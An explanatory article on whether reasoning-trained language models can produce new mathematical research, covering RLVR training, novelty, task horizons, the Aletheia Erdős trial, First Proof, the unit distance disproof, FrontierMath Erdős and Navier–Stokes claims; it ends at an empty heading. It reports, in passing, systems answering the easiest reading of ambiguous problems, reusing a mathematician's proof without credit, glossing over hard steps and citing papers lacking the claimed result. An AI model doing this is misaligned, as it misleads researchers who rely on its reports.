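# Can reasoning-trained language models produce new research results over long horizons?

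## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as a new research result?

A reasoning model is a language model that, after learning from text, is trained further to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and reached the gold-medal standard. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had resolved a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly ninety years.

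Solving an Olympiad problem is a different kind of achievement from producing a new research result. The problem's setters already have a solution, and a contestant can find one in a few hours using school mathematics. A research problem may have no solution, and the relevant methods are scattered across a large literature. Whether reasoning models can do research therefore depends partly on what "new", "long" and "produced by the model" mean.

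### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting base model has learned facts, proofs and programming languages because they help with prediction, but pretraining trains it to produce likely text, whether or not that text is true. According to Feng and colleagues, this gives the model extensive knowledge of mathematics, a superficial grasp of advanced subjects on which little text exists, and a tendency to hallucinate, or present inventions as facts.

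Developers typically next train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Until then, developers usually scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which checks the answer. *SmolTulu* (2024) traces the use of checkable outcomes back to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model learned from its own successful reasoning.

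Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "What is the sum of all multiples of 7 between 1 and 100?" and stores the answer, 735. The model makes eight attempts, each with some lines of working and a final number. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final number is 735 and 0 otherwise, and nothing else affects the reward. If three attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375, so a correct attempt is 0.625 above the average and a wrong one is 0.375 below it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, uses these differences to make the tokens of the better attempts a little more probable and those of the worse attempts a little less probable. Over many thousands of questions, the habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common.

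*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) states the aim compactly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is everything the model $\pi_\theta$ writes in response, $r(x,y)$ is the verifier's reward, and $\theta$ stands for the internal numbers that training adjusts.

In this basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 735 through two errors that cancel out earns full reward. Outcome-only rewards were still enough to elicit strong reasoning, a finding that *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits to Guo and colleagues in 2025. Researchers still dispute whether RLVR teaches new reasoning or selects what the base model could already do. The method also needs a way to check each attempt. An open problem has no stored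 answer, but a proof checker such as Lean (a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof) can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

The Tülu run used only about 10,000 prompts in the last of its three training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. As of 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and their developers do not publish the full details.

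A trained model can put more or less effort into a given problem. The text it writes on the way to an answer is its chain of thought, and the computation it uses while working is test-time compute. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of extra test-time compute by running Deep Think once per problem at each level of compute, without tools, and having people grade the proofs. On Olympiad-style problems, accuracy rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then flattened. A January 2026 model with further training reached the same scores with about a hundredth of the compute. On doctoral-level exercises, accuracy leveled off much lower, and the team concluded that longer thinking alone would not enable the system to do research.

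Developers give reasoning models tools such as code execution and search. An agent is a model that uses such tools in a loop, acting, receiving the result and continuing. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a person supplies a research idea, goals and a list of approaches that have already failed. The agent then formalizes ideas, writes code, runs evaluations, records the outcomes in a report, revises its to-do file and repeats the process for hours or days. It may pursue a dead end for too long, particularly when the initial plan lacks detail.

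### New to whom?

The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes psychological novelty, where an idea is new to whoever generates it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had the idea before.

A proof can be new to the program that finds it but long known to people. Herbert Gelernter described an example in 1963, a geometry program that had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The textbook proof cuts the triangle in two with an extra line. The program instead compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with its corners listed in another order, and the result followed. Pappus had given the same proof in the fourth century. Although the written proofs are the same, Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, refuses to call the program creative, because Pappus imagined lifting the triangle out of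 the plane and setting it down again, whereas the program handled lists of letters and found the proof by brute search.

Even psychological novelty is hard to establish for a language model, because the idea may have been in its training text. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", where the model reproduces something from pretraining without attribution and its chain of thought shows no trace of copying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points to a cleaner experiment, which would train a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and compare its discoveries with what people found later. Historical novelty is also always provisional, because the same idea may turn up in a forgotten remark in an old paper. Historians keep finding such earlier sources for famous ideas.

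A result can also be new in kind, meaning that it introduces a method or concept that changes what other people can do. Most theorems, including good ones, don't do this. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reserves the top of its five-level scale for a system that can achieve this kind of novelty by inventing definitions that make proofs simpler. Its example is the filter, a concept that lets one definition of a limit cover cases that textbooks treat separately.

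Boden's account of how new ideas arise gives this last sense some structure. She names three routes:

- Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and everyone already knew about hearts and pumps.
- Exploration moves through a "conceptual space", an established style of thinking with its own rules, and finds what those rules allow. Chemists did this for many years with the aromatic compounds, the family of molecules related to benzene.
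- Transformation changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. Aromatic chemistry became thinkable only then.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a lane already on the map, and transformation to rerouting the motorway.

Alan Bundy, a researcher in automated reasoning, challenged the distinction between exploration and transformation in a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). He argued that above every space of ideas lies a higher space of possible rule changes, so transforming the lower space is also exploring the higher one. Rugby players, for example, explore the space defined by the rules, and the board that amends those rules explores a space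 of possible rules. Bundy added that with computers, a human programmer has usually built the higher space and so has done the hard part. Boden had already answered a version of this objection by saying that exploration keeps all the starting rules, while transformation changes some of them. She conceded, though, that even a trivial change makes new structures possible, and that someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. That seems right, and it means that experts have to judge whether a result is transformational, often years later, and that no test of the result alone can decide it.

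Work also shouldn't have to involve transformation to count as research. Boden estimates that the vast majority of historically creative work by professional scientists is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it. Her ranking of which kinds of creativity are hardest for AI is less convincing today. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest, because no program had anything like an adult's stock of concepts from which to choose a fitting pair. Pretraining now provides such a stock, which is extremely broad, though shallow in places.

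### How long is a long horizon?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. This measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model ran. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Since May 2026, the page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

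Running time is the clock time between launch and result. The number of dependent steps is a separate measure, which counts the steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the results of those before it. In METR's illustration, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

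OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows how the three measures can differ. Whatever the standing of the proof, OpenAI describes about 10,000 agents working at once, a result about 88 hours after the first launch, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also gives the figure of 10,000 agents. If all of them had run throughout, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. The average agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages. Agents could build on one another's findings, so a line of argument might pass through hundreds of them, but it could contain only as many consecutive steps as fit into 88 hours. That may still be a great many steps at machine speed, but it is not the same as one mathematician spending years on a problem and learning from earlier failures.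 The time a human would need is unknown, because no person has been timed producing this proof.

In research, the steps that depend on earlier ones matter most and are the hardest to measure. METR (2026) warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because all its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve collaboration. A "three-year horizon" might mean that a system could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone.

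### A scale for autonomy and significance

In a paper first posted in February 2026 and since revised, Feng and colleagues described Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They worried that outsiders could not tell a major advance from a trivial result, so they proposed a rating with two axes, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars.

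One axis shows who did the mathematics. At Level H (primarily human), people produce the core content and the AI contributes minor help, such as a literature search or a routine proof the author could have supplied. At Level C (collaboration), both contribute something essential. At Level A (essentially autonomous), the AI generates the core content without essential human intervention. The other axis is a rating of the result, regardless of who produced it.

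| Level | Criterion | The team's rating of its own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | A: answers to all or part of Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional paper | A: Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | A: one paper; C: two papers; H: two papers |
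| 3, major advance | At the level of the five top general mathematics journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and numbered in a public database. The only A2 paper calculates eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia found the calculation using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the question. In Boden's terms, this looks like combination.

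The developers assigned the ratings themselves, and the levels are deliberately coarse. Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, so an A2 rating does not mean that a system is as capable as a mathematician. Level A also allows more human involvement than the word "autonomous" suggests. People posed the eigenweight questions, and they corrected minor inaccuracies for the Erdős problems. Work stays at Level H if a conversation with a model merely inspires a person's key idea. Other scales draw the lines differently. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher*, a person still provides the idea and the research plan. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is how well an agent performs, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without its user. Under any of these scales, then, a high score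 on hard problems does not establish that a system worked alone.

In early 2026, the Aletheia team knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, from April, also found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in searches through a predetermined space. Both judgements predate OpenAI's September announcement about a problem whose solution would belong at Level 4.

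### What a yes would require

A research result from a reasoning model must be correct and, as far as specialists who have searched can tell, new to the human record. To count as correct, a verifier must have accepted it, and the statement checked must be the one people were asking about. A new kind of result would be a greater achievement, but most human research does not produce one.

A new research result must also be worth knowing. A simple program can generate endless correct sums that no one has recorded, but these are not research results. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes recognizing which questions matter as the core of research, and a proof checker can't test for that.

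The model must also have found the result without anyone supplying the decisive idea. This standard is deliberately weaker than the one in *Mathematics* (2025), which forbids human intervention in the choice of data, literature and algorithms, and also requires that a human expert find the statement meaningful. Doctoral students often get their problem and reading list from a supervisor and are still credited with the theorem, unless the supervisor also provides the construction that makes the proof work. A prompt can give either kind of help, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to proving and to disproving the Navier–Stokes statement, and later gave agents its system's own solution of a related problem. Deciding whether such help contained the decisive idea requires comparing the prompts with the proof.

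## What did the first trials on open mathematical problems show?

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35 out of 42 points. Deep Think's score was officially certified, whereas former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A year later, an openly documented system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models also reached gold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders gave it 30 points, one above the cutoff. The developers also had AI models grade the proofs, and on Problems 3 and 6 those models credited proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders.

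Answers to open problems are harder to grade because there is no official solution to compare them with, and someone must also check whether an older paper already contains the answer.

### Erdős problems and forgotten papers

The Erdős problems became a popular testing ground because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, had collected them in one place. According to Quanta Magazine, he started in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. A problem labeled "open" on his website may therefore already have been solved.

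In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the claim, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that people had already published. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems for which the model found published solutions and ten others for which it found partial progress. These literature searches were useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already settled.

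In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't check whether the result is new. Problem 397 turned out to match a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

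These were all reported successes, and nobody outside could tell how many failures lay behind them. Google DeepMind's Aletheia team tried to find out by running its agent on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. The agent returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them. Feng and colleagues give the figures from which this breakdown follows:

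| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer that the agent considered potentially correct | 488 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, for all or part of the problem | 4 |

When a problem's wording was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even when a specialist would have seen at once that Erdős meant something else. Most of the 50 problems it misread became trivial as a result.

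The count of new results has also changed. Feng's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), the first report on the trial, listed five new results and eight known ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) repeats those figures. The later paper on the trial lists four new results and nine known ones. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of the nine, Problem 1089, though the paper's authors apparently didn't realize they had settled a question of Erdős's. The team concluded that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, which fits the low ratings it gave its four new solutions.

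Four out of 700 is about 0.6%, but this is only a rough success rate because some of the problems weren't open to begin with, and the first round of graders may have discarded good proofs. Most of these graders weren't specialists in the relevant area, and they worked quickly, accepting that their judgements would be noisier. Still, the trial suggested much more modest abilities than the announcements had.

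### First Proof

Another way to avoid forgotten papers is to use problems whose solutions have never been published. In the experiment *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already solved each one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and had kept the proofs off the internet. They posted encrypted answers, released the questions on February 5, 2026, and published the solutions on February 13.

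Problem 6 is to determine whether every network contains a reasonably large set of nodes whose connections to one another make up only a small part of the network's structure, in a precise algebraic sense. Most of the questions were lemmas, steps toward a larger theorem, and many would not have merited their own paper. Each was certain to have a solution of manageable length, unlike an open problem.

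Anyone could take part. The organizers wanted to learn what AI systems could do on their own, but they didn't enforce any limit on human help or grade the answers. The results therefore rest on the judgement of the experts who examined them afterwards:

| System | Problems solved, in the view of most experts | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, in the organizers' own tests | 9, 10 | One attempt, with no follow-up |
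| Aletheia | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Staff pasted in the questions unchanged and ran the agent twice |
| OpenAI's internal model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Staff suggested strategies, passed on feedback and selected attempts |
| A system run by researchers at Cursor, a coding-software company | 6 | None, according to the Aletheia team |

Aletheia's total of six counts every problem solved in at least one of two runs. One run solved four problems and the other five, and three of the twelve answers that passed the agent's own check were wrong or inadequate. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for Problem 8. Problem 7 was the most substantial success. A 2023 book had listed it as an open problem, and Aletheia's argument differed enough from the organizers' unpublished solution that Feng and colleagues considered the argument worth a separate paper.

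OpenAI at first also counted Problem 2 among its successes. It posted its attempts on February 14, just after the deadline, and withdrew the claim within a week. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians convinced the company that the proof was wrong. The attempts were written proofs that had not been checked in Lean, so OpenAI's confidence depended on the people who had read them, and specialists found a flaw that the first readers had missed. An AI system could solve the problem, since all four experts who examined Aletheia's proof accepted it.

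OpenAI's other five proofs are harder to interpret as evidence of autonomy. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, or asked it to expand a proof after an expert commented. The model was also still in training that week. It could solve Problems 9 and 10 at the start, then solved Problem 6, and solved Problem 4 two days later. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

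Between them, these systems solved eight of the ten problems. Nobody produced a credible proof of Problem 1 or Problem 3, even though a sketch of the solution to Problem 1 was available online.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers found some solutions in the first batch nearly impossible to vet and often couldn't tell how much a system had done by itself. They ran all the systems themselves for a second batch in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, allowing 24 hours and no human interaction after the start. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one.

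At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where passing meant that the proof needed at most minor revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, in Scientific American, reported that the best system got six or seven "basically right". One system solved Problem 5, on randomly driven differential equations, using an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. The referees repeatedly complained that proofs covered routine steps in great detail but treated the hard one too briefly, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

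A correct proof of an unpublished statement may still contain little that is new, as happened with Problem 2. The problem resembled one that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof, and some reused his terminology and even the letters in his diagrams without crediting him. The organizers noted that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission.

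Better results could also be expensive. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for the whole batch, while a system that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built around the same model cost $4,799. Outside the official test, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) counts a system called Ansatz as having passed all ten problems. That score is not comparable with the referees' verdicts, because AI models approved nine of the solutions and the tenth was only partial.

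### The unit distance problem

First Proof tested whether models could prove results that a specialist had recently proved. In May 2026, a model solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for almost eighty years.

The question, which Erdős posed in 1946, is how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because almost every point has four nearest neighbors and each pair contains two points.

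Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance within the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, $1+64$ and $16+49$, so a point well inside the grid has sixteen others at distance $\sqrt{65}$. If the whole grid is then shrunk until that distance equals one unit, it contains about $8n$ unit pairs. Other numbers have more such representations, but they tend to be larger, and the corresponding distance must still fit inside the grid. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like

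$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. As $n$ increases, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better: the count could never keep pace with $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta$ above zero, however small. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500.

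On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Its construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The model's proof didn't give a value for $\delta$, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works. The new formula overtakes the old one only for extremely large sets of points. If $C$ were 1, for example, $n$ would need more than $10^{30}$ digits. But the conjecture was about eventual growth, so any fixed positive $\delta$ is enough to refute it. The exact growth rate remains unknown, and the best upper bound, from 1984, is of order $n^{4/3}$.

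The construction extends Erdős's own idea. Points on a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. In this system 65 splits into four factors:

$$65=(2+i)(2-i)(3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying $2+i$ by $3+2i$ gives $4+7i$, and multiplying it by $3-2i$ gives $8-i$. Both products are $\sqrt{65}$ from zero, so combining factors in different ways produces the many equal distances. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create far more differences of length one.

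The model also had to prove that suitable systems exist. It used infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems, each extending the last in a tightly controlled way. It also used Golod–Shafarevich theory, which gives conditions under which such a sequence never ends. Number theorists knew both tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to distances in the plane.

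Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Noga Alon of Princeton found the answer surprising and the use of number theory elegant. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when considering whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, because it showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI had chosen which mathematicians saw the proof early, but Bloom had publicly corrected the company seven months before, which makes his praise somewhat more credible.

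In Boden's terms this is a striking combination of established tools with a problem where few people would have thought to use them. It is a much stronger result than anything in the Aletheia trial. But we can't tell from it how often a model can do this, because OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without giving the size of the collection or the number of failures.

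### A trial that counted the failures

More successes followed over the summer. On July 19, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a well-known question in algebra, and credited the discovery to Claude Fable 5. On August 1, OpenAI released results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that it didn't disclose how many. Without that number, we can't tell how often OpenAI's attempts succeeded.

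In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint about AI mathematics in general. He added that developers often don't report what a result cost or how much humans guided the work, and that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to address these issues. The research organization Epoch AI released the benchmark on September 1.

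Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He had criticized using his list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty, so he picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

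Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance and no internet access. It could use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt ended when the model submitted a valid proof or disproof in Lean, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. One of the two, Problem 74, concerns networks that are almost two-colorable, meaning that once a few links are removed, two colors are enough to color the nodes so that no linked nodes match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network might still need infinitely many colors. Astra proved that if the network is close enough to two-colorable, three colors always suffice. The other, Problem 126, concerns how many different primes must divide the sums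 of pairs drawn from a set of numbers. The solutions cost $218 and $247, and each took about 15 hours.

Epoch's further runs make it unlikely that Astra's lead of two solutions to zero was luck, which the scores alone could not rule out. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts and Problem 126 in all four, so it could reliably solve two problems that the other models had failed to solve. The same runs, which had larger budgets and varying setups, added three more solutions. One disproved Problem 1, a conjecture from 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Astra had also solved that problem in the main trial, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the solution cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

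Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. With the failures included, the main trial suggests a success rate of about 3% and a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. Someone who had heard only about the five solutions could have concluded that the model solves famous problems for a few hundred dollars each.

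The benchmark may still understate what models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model could find a similar proof and still score zero if it couldn't write it in Lean.

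The results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. They show that more of the problems could be solved than the first trial found, but comparing them with the 3% would require knowing how much computation they took and how many attempts failed.

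## What have models claimed to prove since September 2026?

On September 1, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Over the next twelve weeks, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced full or partial solutions to three of the six. The two companies and a small startup also claimed to have proved or refuted several other well-known conjectures.

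### Navier–Stokes and Euler

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. When the fluid's density is constant, they read

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The prize question is whether a motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, or "blow up", with the speed somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, because it is made of molecules, but the answer shows whether the equations themselves can break down.

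The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Under statements A and B, every smooth start leads to a motion that stays smooth forever if there is no outside force, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats itself in every direction (B). Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a breakdown can occur in those same two settings. Allowing a force only in C and D makes all four statements easier to prove.

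OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Proving C would not disprove A, so what happens without a force remains open. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without the force.

The problem is hard because the force must be smooth. Otherwise, one could pick any motion that blows up, insert it into the equation and define $f$ as whatever is left over. That force would usually become infinite too, so it would simply impose the breakdown. OpenAI's system had to find a motion whose terms in the equation grow without bound but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth remainder. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

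Much of the strategy came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, two mathematicians in Madrid. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to build singularities without computer simulation, which the two then extended. They stack an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and the combined motion blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, but the combined force was rough. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to build such a sequence with a smooth combined force, and two groups using AI appear to have succeeded within weeks of each other.

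Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on this in a personal capacity, announced late on September 7 that they had found a blowup in the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the result as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes, which adds viscosity. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion, so it makes a blowup harder to produce. Most of their year of work went slowly, but by August 22 they had a proof that Lean accepted. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex and Astra, according to the news site Forkast. They also found blowups for several related fluid equations and say they have a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, though it is unverified. Terence Tao called the work a "remarkable achievement" and saw no fundamental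 obstacle to extending it to the full Navier–Stokes equations.

OpenAI started its own run after hearing rumors of this work, when it had been training the new model for only four days. Staff gave the agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code, and divided them into groups whose members could message one another. Alongside the Millennium problems, staff posed some that they expected to be easier, including whether the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this question for about 50 hours and found that blow-up can occur without the force that Alpöge and Buckmaster had needed.

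The Euler result surprised OpenAI's staff, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in the prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it mid-run. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, a coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. The group of 10,000 agents finished the proof on September 5. If the Euler run began at the start of the 88 hours, the agents had its solution for at most 38 of them. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

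The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens the agents produced on all the problems. On a call with reporters, OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, who writes a software blog, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, roughly ten thousand times as much as either of Astra's counted solutions in Epoch's Erdős trial. The internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra's public price suggests.

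Lean accepted the proof, but researchers have since found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. The leader of that study still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution.

### Hundreds of results from one release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. Nearly every result reportedly came from one agent and one prompt, rather than from a swarm of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy. The company also published figures on how many problems the model had tried and ten summaries of its reasoning.

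OpenAI reportedly posed about 4,000 problems. The 372 families of manuscripts equal 9.3% of that number, but this is not the model's success rate, because one family may answer several problems or fully answer none. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says the release contains both solutions and progress. The model made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but did not solve it. Some of the results may also be wrong, since only about a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*.

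The 4,000 figure is also hard to interpret because, as in the Aletheia trial, some of the problems may already have been solved or may have been worded ambiguously. The 9.3% can't be compared with the 3% in Epoch's trial of harder problems, since the same model would have scored higher on easier questions.

The three-hour average covers only the results that OpenAI released, so it excludes time spent on failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts had taken three hours each, the average would be about 32 hours per family, which is still far less computation than the Navier–Stokes run used. The release suggests that the model could produce many new results with little computation, provided that most of the unformalized proofs are correct. It doesn't show how likely the model is to solve a problem that a mathematician brings to it.

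### Waves and needles

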